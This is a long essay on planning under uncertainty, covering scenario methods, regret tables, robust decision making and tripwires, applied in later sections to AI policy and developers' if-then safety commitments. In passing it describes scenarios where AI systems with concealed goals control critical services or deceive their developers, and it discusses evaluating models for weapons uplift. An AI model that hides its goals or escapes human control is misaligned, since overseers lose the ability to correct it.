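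Schoemaker argues that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a single event within it, although adding detail can never make a story more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. A planner can exploit the same bias by telling managers a vivid story about a future they have dismissed, so that they take it more seriously and widen their ranges.

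By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The students forecast such things as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over the next five decades, so nobody could check whether the extra confidence was justified. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because only Kuhn and Sniezek's had a control group, or because the business students knew more about their subject.

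In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to work through detailed scenarios of those countries' futures. The possible outcomes excluded one another and covered every case, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to more. The effect was stronger among "foxes", his term for people who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but they could imagine more of the scenarios happening.

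Suppose an expert gives four futures probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. She then spends an afternoon thinking about each and raises them to 45%, 40%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 145%. Dividing each figure by 1.45 restores the total to 100%, but the least likely future has still risen from 10% to 17%, because she has a better story for it and not because she has new evidence. Unpacking a possibility into its parts has the same effect.

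Phadnis and colleagues came closer to how organisations use the method by running workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing real investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. A few days before each workshop, the participants, who included company executives and government planners, said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. After discussing the scenario with their group, participants each divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three that seemed wasteful in that future. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon everyone saw the results from all the scenarios, and at the end they answered the questions a third time.

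| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments considered | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of before-and-after judgements | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Confidence before | 158 "highly certain" | 0.811 on average |
| Confidence after | 157 "highly certain" | 0.814 on average |

So the experts changed their minds about many investments, but their overall confidence did not change. At the transport department, the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. This study had no control group either, and some answers would have changed even if people had only filled in the questionnaire twice.

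The result from the morning session is more convincing because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random. After working with only one scenario, experts became more favourable to an investment that did well in it and less favourable to one that did badly. This shift is useful if they go on to see the other scenarios, but an expert who sees only one may leave with a recommendation that suits that scenario.

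After seeing all the scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments. For instance, an agency might buy the land for a railway now and decide later whether to build it. This preference is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring readiness for an unlisted event, because an agency with more options may be better able to respond to something nobody foresaw.

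The researchers otherwise measured the width of ranges, confidence, probabilities and recommendations. In the third student experiment, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded and more satisfied with the quality of their decisions. In a separate study, companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but this may be because successful companies are more likely to take up the method.

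None of these studies confronted people with an event that was missing from their scenarios and measured how well they coped. A researcher could test this with two groups of grid managers, one of which had spent a day on scenarios of storms and fuel shortages. A month later, the researcher would give both groups a simulated battery surge and time how long each took to restore power. Without such a test, the claim that scenarios prepare people for unforeseen events is plausible but unproven.

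### Three ways of writing the future of AI

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test their policies against.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Some of the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Few job losses, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
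| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | People still oversee most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks | Systems with concealed goals control critical services |

The method is a larger version of the one the benefits department used. For an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, the Office took five uncertainties, each with two extremes, giving 32 combinations. Analysts removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The new set uses much the same uncertainties, with job losses as a separate sixth. All the scenarios leave out action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each and see what difference it makes.

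The Office assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and says the real future will contain elements of all of them. It suggests that officials ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their plans would fail, and what they would need to monitor to know which scenario was emerging.

The range of scenarios has changed quickly since the 2023 set. The old scenario "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even in "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all software, and progress slows only after 2028. By contrast, in "The Plateau", the slow scenario in a set of five by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, models in 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks. An official who tested her plan only against the older idea of slow progress would have prepared it for a future that the government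 now considers unlikely.

Users can also narrow the range of scenarios themselves. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the last three in the table. It reasoned that the important question for the health service was how to use advanced AI, no longer whether it would exist. This made the exercise more manageable, but the department could not then use it to find out which plans would waste money if progress slowed.

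The International Monetary Fund's January 2026 update to its *World Economic Outlook* used a narrower pair of scenarios. In one, investors decide that AI companies are overvalued, and the fall in share prices slows the world economy. In the other, AI raises productivity sooner than expected and growth is faster. Both are variations on the Fund's central forecast. They can help a finance ministry estimate how far its tax revenue might fall, but Wack would probably have called them first-generation scenarios, because they quantify a better and a worse outcome of an obvious uncertainty.

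*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single detailed story that runs month by month until AI is doing most AI research. It then splits into two endings, in which the leading company either races ahead or slows down. The writers called the story their best guess at what might happen, so they could grade it as a forecast. They later judged that in 2025 AI had advanced at about 65% of the story's pace where they could measure it, and that most of the other predictions for that year were on schedule.

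If that pace had continued, an event the story places two years after publication would have happened after about three. This is only a rough guide, because the story's later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development. The grade for 2025 is also weak evidence of whether those chapters, which involve espionage and deceptive AI systems, will prove right.

The three approaches suit different purposes. A reader of *AI 2027* can follow how one development might lead to another, and can later check the dates against what happened. The government's five scenarios are harder to check, but an official who uses them is less likely to plan around one date.

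### Attaching losses to a story

Officials who find Take-Off alarming still don't know how much to spend on preventing it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting, which estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be.

Their model is a real exercise in which American insurers, under a federal programme, have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the time of day, 100 pounds of explosive, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened, so the insurers could not look up past claims, but they could work out which insured buildings and employees were in the path of the dust.

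Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure aims to move events from the last group into the second before history moves them into the first:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe caused by AI.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses if it happened.
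3. The underwriters also revise their estimates in the light of real events.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for the overall risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

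X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The average loss per year is then the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose the grid company had commissioned a story about a battery surge, and underwriters had estimated that such a surge had a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost £150 million, for an average loss of £3 million a year. A second story, about sabotage of the control software, might describe an event with a 0.5% chance each year and a cost of £1 billion, which would add £5 million. A company that relied only on its own history would have counted both risks as zero.

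The company can add the two figures only if the stories don't overlap. If saboteurs might cause the battery surge, the company would count some of the same losses twice. It also has to decide how specific a story should be. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday is almost zero, but the government wants to know about all similar attacks. The details make the losses easier to estimate but the probability harder to use, because the underwriters have to judge how many other attacks the story represents.

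Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers and underwriters independent. Tetlock's experiment supports this, because it suggests that someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe convincing is likely to overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to include the points at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. Readers can then use the stories to look for safeguards as well as to estimate losses.

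Their case rests on a mathematical model, not a trial with real underwriters. The model assumes that people never forget an imagined event and that the decision-maker learns of every one. Real organisations fall short of this, and people can overlook even a published scenario. The total includes only events that someone has imagined, so it will be too low if the worst ones are missing, however carefully the underwriters work.

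### Vivid stories and short lists

Critics of scenarios worry that readers will treat a vivid story as a forecast. The label "not a prediction" is unlikely to prevent this, because extra detail readily makes a story seem more probable. *AI 2027* shows how a story's date can differ from its writers' beliefs, though a reader who remembers only the title will probably remember 2027. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, well before the dates given by the accompanying model and by Eli Lifland, one of the writers. These dates need not contradict each other, because if a long delay is possible, the most likely year can come well before the date by which the event has an even chance of happening.

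Leaving out probabilities, as the UK government does, avoids false precision. But a minister with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off and how much on Slow Burn. If nobody gives her probabilities, she will rely on her own. She may never state them, and the scenario she found most gripping may strongly influence them.

A short list of scenarios can also look complete. People who saw a fault tree with half its main branches missing gave far too little probability to "all other problems", and readers of five well-made scenarios may do the same. The Government Office for Science's scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, but it acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could keep the use of very capable systems low. The scenarios also leave out a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. In the two where progress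 is slow, the causes are shortages, technical limits or conflict.

The Office offers some protection against this by recommending a separate exercise in which officials imagine that a trusted policy fails, that a trend they rely on stops, or that something they don't expect happens. One of its examples is a welcome surprise, in which every country supports the same safety standards for AI. The exercise can expose a weak plan, but it covers only the surprises that officials think of.

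J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to connect scenarios with probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Planners first write a set of contrasting scenarios. For each one, they identify near-term events that would suggest the world is heading that way, and turn these into questions with clear answers and deadlines. Forecasters then give probabilities and update them as news comes in. Planners use a cluster of questions for each scenario because the answer to any single question provides little evidence about the distant future.

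The benefits department could ask whether tribunals will overturn more than a tenth of its AI-assisted decisions next year. Its planners might give this a 20% chance if the AI is on the way to being reliable and a 70% chance if it isn't. If they began with even odds and the answer is yes, the odds that the AI is unreliable become 7 to 2, or about 78%. Forecasters can give an earlier indication. If they raise their probability of a yes from 30% to 60% in March, the department can slow its staff cuts before the year is over.

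This answers the first criticism better than the second. Once planners tie a story to dated questions, readers can see which parts are coming true, and over time the forecasters build a record that others can check. The writers also have to choose a measure and a threshold before they can use a claim such as "AI becomes reliable" as a question. But the link between next year's answer and the state of the world in 2030 is still a matter of judgement, and good forecasters may be badly wrong about AI in particular, as the superforecasters were about the Mathematical Olympiad.

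Because the questions come from the scenarios, they have the same gaps. Forecasters will spend their time on tribunals and prices, and perhaps nobody will ask about what matters most. But questions about the settled elements can sometimes reveal that something is missing. The department's planners expected applications to rise by 2% to 4% a year in all four futures. Suppose they rise by 60% in the first year because applicants are using AI too, and it fills in the long form in five minutes. None of the scenarios allowed for that, so the planners can't use the result to work out which of the four futures they are in, but they can see that they need to write a new set of scenarios.

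## Choosing plans that do not depend on one forecast

The benefits department has to decide by spring whether to sign the contract, however many scenarios it writes. Even if its planners disagree about which future is most likely, or think that nobody could know, they can ask how badly each plan would turn out in each future and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them.

### A table of losses

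Suppose the planners set aside the number of suppliers and ask only how soon AI will be good enough to judge disputed claims. Under the slow plan, the department assumes this will take a long time, keeps all 6,000 caseworkers and buys them a new office system. Under the fast plan, it signs the seven-year contract and cuts the staff to 1,500. Under the staged plan, it signs for two years with an option to renew, and keeps 3,000 caseworkers until it has evidence that the AI is good enough. The planners estimate the losses in millions of pounds, counting the best result in the table as zero.

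| | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plan | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Fast plan | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Staged plan | 15 | 15 | 35 |

They then work out each plan's regret, which is how much more it loses in a given future than the best plan for that future. If progress is fast, the fast plan is best and loses 10. The slow plan loses 100, so its regret is 90.

| | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
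|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plan | 0 | 25 | 90 | 90 |
| Fast plan | 50 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Staged plan | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A planner who wants to minimize her largest regret chooses the staged plan and needs no probabilities to do so.

She can check that choice if she is willing to make a rough assumption about probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that progress is not slow, and suppose medium and fast progress are equally likely. The slow plan loses nothing if progress is slow and otherwise loses 70 on average, halfway between 40 and 100. The staged plan loses 15 if progress is slow and otherwise loses 25 on average.

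- Slow plan: 70*p*
- Staged plan: 15(1 − *p*) + 25*p* = 15 + 10*p*

The two plans have equal expected losses when 60*p* = 15, so the staged plan has the lower expected loss once *p* passes 25%. To choose between them, she only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 25%. Two colleagues who estimate it at 30% and 70% should both prefer the staged plan. The fast plan becomes the best of the three only when *p* is above about 78%.

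The 25% threshold depends on medium and fast progress being equally likely. If fast progress were impossible, the threshold would be 37.5%, and if medium progress were impossible, it would be about 19%. So a planner whose range for *p* lies above 37.5% should prefer the staged plan to the slow one, whatever she thinks about the split between medium and fast progress. If her range runs from 10% to 60%, she can't yet choose this way.

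The table leaves out a fourth future, in which applicants also use AI and applications surge. The fast plan would then lose the least, 30, because its contract obliges the supplier to process every claim. The slow plan would lose 70 because its 6,000 caseworkers would fall behind. The staged plan would lose the most, 110, because its short contract limits how many claims the AI will process and half the caseworkers would be gone. Adding this future to the table makes the largest regrets 90 for the slow plan, 50 for the fast plan and 80 for the staged plan, which falls from first place to second.

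Considering the surge would change the largest regret by the same amount even if the surge had a one-in-a-million chance. Expected losses are less sensitive to unlikely events. If *p* was 40% before anyone thought of the surge, the staged plan keeps the lowest expected loss until the surge's chance reaches about 18%. The planners may not need to decide whether the chance is that high either, since they could ask the supplier to remove the limit.

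Adding a bad plan to the list can also change how the others rank on regret. Suppose someone proposes putting the department's money into AI companies' shares, which would lose 200 if progress is slow and 100 if it is medium but gain 30 if it is fast. Nobody would choose this plan, but in the original three futures it raises the staged plan's largest regret to 65, because the best result under fast progress is now a gain of 30. The fast plan's largest regret stays at 50, so it now ranks above the staged plan. Planners should therefore leave out options they would never take, and distrust a ranking that changes when they remove one.

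### Running a plan through many futures

Three futures are few enough to work through by hand, but a water company or an army faces far more. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed using computers to examine a vast range of futures and design near-term actions that hold up across them. In this method, known as robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they would usually start with a forecast and look for the best plan.

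*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps for choosing a plan that does not depend on one forecast. The decision-makers first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and record how the plan performs. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. The decision-makers use these conditions to revise the plan, or to judge whether a safer version is worth its cost, and the analysts repeat the test.

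The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, tried this in 2007. Two years earlier it had adopted a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. Analysts from RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and how much of the plan the agency would carry out. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

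The analysts had varied six uncertain quantities, and a combination of three explained the plan's failures: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share soaking into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Without that combination, the plan should do reasonably well.

The analysts then tried an adaptive version, in which the agency would start with the same projects but compare projected supply with demand every five years and take further action if the gap had passed a set limit. This reduced the number of high-cost cases from 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. Carrying out every proposed improvement would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to do.

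Most of the gain came from the promise to check and adjust. In the simulations the agency always kept that promise, but a real agency might have new managers or no money when the time came. The 120 failures in 200 cases also don't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the analysts were exploring assumptions whose likelihood nobody knew. The revised plan did better in the model, but the results can't show how much money it saved.

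The method can also settle an argument when the forecast behind it remains uncertain. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, when Congress was considering renewing the programme, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

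RAND's analysts varied that payment from nothing to the whole loss, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. The programme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. Members of Congress therefore only had to judge whether their successors would pay almost nothing, rather than predict how much they would pay. Congress renewed the programme, and Lempert and colleagues think the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are describing their own institute's work.

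However, all the simulated futures come from one model. If the grid forecaster ran her weather model ten thousand times, none of the simulated winters would include a battery surge, because the model has no batteries in it. Robust decision making protects a planner well against wrong values for the variables in her model, but it protects her against an excluded event only if some bad combination of those values happens to do similar damage.

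### Examining what a plan takes for granted

A planner can look for what the model lacks by examining the plan itself. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists assumption-based planning among the methods that robust decision making draws on. RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had been trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method in which planners first list the assumptions whose failure would force the organisation to change its plan significantly. They then identify which of these could plausibly fail in the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts to watch, "shaping actions" that make the assumption more likely to hold, and "hedging actions" that prepare for its failure. To find a hedge, they imagine that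 the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates this with a dinner date on Friday. Someone with an unreliable car can have it repaired, which is a shaping action. He can also ask a neighbour today whether he may borrow hers on Friday, which is a hedging action. But an assumption he never noticed making, such as that his guest likes seafood, may still ruin the evening. Dewar therefore suggests showing the list of assumptions to someone outside the planning team, who may see at once what is missing.

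Planners often find it easier to suppose that one of their assumptions is false than to imagine an event from scratch. The grid forecaster assumed that her company would have six hours' notice of a peak. If she had asked what the company would do without that notice, she could have seen the need for a fast-starting reserve without thinking of batteries.

The second step can undo this advantage. Dewar and colleagues count an assumption as vulnerable only if planners can name a plausible change that would break it. If nobody could have named such a change for the assumption of six hours' notice, the forecaster would have dropped that assumption from the list. A planner who worries about excluded events should keep it anyway, at least when the hedge takes few resources.

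A new plan also brings its own assumptions. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories, and so depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. The benefits department's staged plan likewise depends on the supplier agreeing to renew and on claims staying within the contract's limit.

Planners who identify an assumption still have to prepare for it to fail. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one. Dewar writes that the company was "not entirely prepared for a downturn" but not entirely surprised either. Its planners had begun to withhold judgement about the boom but had not had time to hedge.

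There is little evidence of how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's value, and that following one plan for years proves little unless someone follows a rival plan alongside it. They judge their method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because planners could find a method useful and still be unprepared.

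### Planning for AI without an arrival date

The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. That is a reason to check its claims against its sources, as readers should with any review.

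Forecasts of advanced AI differ so much that a planner could hardly rely on any one of them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of all human labour. Sarma and colleagues consider the movement towards earlier dates a fairly robust signal, along with trends in computing power and investment, but they give specific dates their lowest rating.

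The reviewers recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to improvise for. The reviewers want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

Many people argue that governments should plan for AGI to arrive early because acting too late would do more harm than acting too soon. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that the shift towards forecasts of earlier arrival strengthened the case for precautionary planning. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, governments will have paid early for expertise and testing that are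 useful anyway.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that rules written too soon may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument from unequal harms could justify almost any amount of precaution.

In the benefits department's table, preparing for slow progress and getting fast progress leads to a loss of 100, while the opposite mistake leads to a loss of 50. Even with these unequal losses, a planner choosing between only the slow and fast plans would need a rough idea of the chance of medium or fast progress, because the fast plan has the lower expected loss only when that chance is above about 48%. Adding the staged plan helps because it reduces the loss from both mistakes.

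Sarma and colleagues then sort policies by how far they depend on timing:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now, whatever the forecast |
| Research funding, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously, because stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Security and safety measures | When systems show dangerous abilities, ideally before release, and assuming the earlier plausible dates |
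| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems built in advance |

The plan in the last row is the most fragile. Governments need years to pass laws and set up retraining programmes, so they have to start before there is evidence of job losses, though they can wait for that evidence before spending the money on retraining. If AI replaced many office workers within a year or two, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to train for.

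Even the preparations in the first row would not work in every future. The reviewers note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, which would be too soon for many of these preparations to be ready. For example, a new testing institute that takes five years to staff would help if AGI arrived between 2035 and 2050, but not if it arrived in 2029. The reviewers conclude that governments should start immediately and give priority to what they can do quickly.

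### Limiting the damage or preventing it

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing AI policy on probabilities of catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes their alternative. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as other general technologies did, and people to remain in control of it. But they want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if those expectations are wrong. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep functioning.

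They divide resilience policies into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press, the second builds technical knowledge and expertise in government, and the third includes early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call these three "no regret" policies. That can't be strictly true, because the money might have done more good elsewhere, but the regret is probably small.

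The fourth group, which includes encouraging competition and the open release of AI models, is harder to defend on Narayanan and Kapoor's own terms. They accept that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, yet recommend pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course. But once a company has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so a government that changes its mind can affect only later models.

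They reject nonproliferation, their term for restricting who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and costs keep falling. If everyone relies on the restriction, one leaked model can leave them undefended. They also think compromise is unlikely to work, because guarding against a superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while guarding against human misuse means spreading it out. If they are right, there may be no policy that does tolerably well in both futures.

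The AI Futures Project disputes the forecast behind this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, and will become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about its limits irrelevant. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology and takes a position between the two sides. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly. But he thinks even its developers can't predict its dangers, and that this justifies the government in stopping companies from selling some products.

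The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answers him by arguing that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, so a restriction delays them only by months unless the government keeps tightening it. It cites encryption software, whose export the US government once restricted. The government investigated a programmer for releasing some, but later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For biological weapons, the paper prefers barriers further along the attacker's path, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

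They concede that AI could briefly give attackers an advantage, as happened when viruses first spread across the internet. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, while a restriction may need only an order from the president.

The two sides disagree less about misuse than they seem to. Screening DNA orders is itself a way of preventing an attack, so they disagree mostly about where to block one. A restriction that lasts a few months can also be worth having if defenders use the time. Suppose hospitals need four months to repair a weakness that attackers will have the tools to exploit in three. Delaying the attackers by two months lets the hospitals finish first, but only postpones the attack if the hospitals don't start the repairs.

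The argument for prevention is stronger when the danger is an AI system that people can't control, because a society can recover only if somebody is still able to repair the damage. The regret rule doesn't settle this dispute. If one future in the table carries a loss of a million, the rule will favour whichever plan avoids that loss, however unlikely that future is. The planner therefore can't avoid judging probability, because she has to decide whether that future is plausible enough to include. The thresholds may still help her with other choices.

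People can sometimes agree on a policy while disagreeing about the forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI as merely a new tool, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so powerful, Western countries would take too great a risk by slowing their defences while their adversaries speed up their attacks.

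### Paying for flexibility

If progress is slow, the slow plan loses nothing, while the staged plan loses the £15 million the department spends on flexibility it doesn't need. With only a 10% chance of medium or fast progress, the staged plan's expected loss is £16 million and the slow plan's is £7 million. A planner with good evidence that progress will be slow should therefore choose the slow plan.

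Flexibility is also worth less if nobody uses it. The staged plan lets the department reconsider after two years, but its managers may be too busy that spring, or the supplier's staff may have become so useful that nobody wants to. The department would then have paid for the chance to reconsider without using it.

An organisation can sometimes hedge by dividing its effort instead. *Broad Timelines* recommends that people working on the risks of AI treat their efforts as a portfolio, since nobody knows when AI will have its largest effects. Some could work on projects that help only if those effects come soon, and others on projects that need twenty years. This works less well for the department. If half its offices followed the slow plan and half the fast plan, it would lose 25, 30 or 55, depending on the speed of progress, and the staged plan does better in all three futures.

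A robust plan can differ from a cautious one. Suppose the department could refuse AI altogether and hire enough staff to cope with anything, at a loss of 34 in every future. A purely cautious planner, who looks only at the worst loss, would choose this over the staged plan, whose worst loss is 35. But the largest regret from refusing AI is 34, compared with 25 for the staged plan. Refusing AI loses 1 less than the staged plan if progress is fast, and 19 more if progress is slow or medium.

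Robust planning can also be a reason to act sooner. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observe that people facing uncertainty often do nothing. For climate change, they suggest requiring emissions cuts with a "safety valve" that keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive. A government could then begin without first settling what the cuts will cost.

Two recent RAND papers make a similar case to governments competing over AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as central to a competitive strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. It presents this strategy as neither a way to win the race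 to advanced AI nor a way to slow it down.

This advice suits a government, which has to live with whatever happens, better than it suits some competing companies. If progress is fast, the fast plan loses 10 and the staged plan loses 35, and in a market where the leader takes nearly all the profit, that gap could put a company out of business. An investor who backs ten such companies can afford nine failures, so she may want each to bet heavily on a different future, but the companies' employees can't spread their risk that way.

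## Tripwires: stating in advance what will trigger action

The benefits department's staged plan works only if somebody acts when the evidence arrives. By then the managers who wrote the plan may have left, and the supplier will have its own view of what the evidence means. The department can protect itself by setting a tripwire before it signs the contract. This means choosing an indicator, stating a threshold, and committing to what it will do if the indicator crosses it.

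| Part of the tripwire | The department's choice | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of AI-assisted decisions that tribunals overturn | Everyone cites the figures that suit them |
| Threshold | More than 10% over three months | Managers argue about how bad is bad enough |
| Who measures | The tribunal service | The supplier grades its own work |
| How often | Every month | The news comes too late |
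| Who must act | The director of operations | Each office waits for another |
| What they will do | Stop the staff cuts and give disputed claims back to caseworkers | They hold a meeting to discuss the options |

Without the last two parts, the department has only a signpost. It would know that appeals were going badly but would still have to decide what to do, when the people who signed the contract had good reason to ask for another three months of data.

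### From military warning to AI

The word "tripwire" comes from the wire that soldiers stretch across a path to set off a flare or a mine. During the Cold War, Western intelligence analysts kept lists of things the Soviet Union would probably have to do before attacking, such as calling up reservists and moving fuel forward, and checked them regularly to gain warning time. In 1973, Israel planned on getting 48 hours' warning of a war from its intelligence service, long enough to call up the reserves, but the firm warning came less than 12 hours before the attack.

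Bruce Pease, a former US intelligence analyst, writes in The Cipher Brief that warning is easier than forecasting, because an analyst can warn of a possibility without judging how likely it is. When nobody can make a good forecast and the stakes are high, he recommends at least choosing some indicators. To detect AI that is approaching human reasoning, he would watch for a machine that can tell a fact from an assertion, notices when something it should expect is absent, and asks "Why?" But he gives no test for these abilities, so two officials could watch the same system and disagree for years about whether it had them. He also doesn't say what action to take if a machine does have them.

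*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes tripwires for AI developers. A developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR in 2023. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also credits the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy.

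His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release or even store the model.

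Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Researchers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where advice helps most. Usually they just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. This is cheap but can only rule danger out, because a model that answers well might still be a poor adviser. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorised the answers. Karnofsky therefore proposes leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near.

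This kind of promise suits people who are withholding judgement. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who never expects it can both agree to it, since the second person expects it to require little beyond the tests. Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six capabilities to prepare for. He accepts that the approach works less well for harms that build up through many small incidents, and that the worst risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Some safeguards could still help with unforeseen risks. Securing model weights, for example, makes them harder to steal for any purpose.

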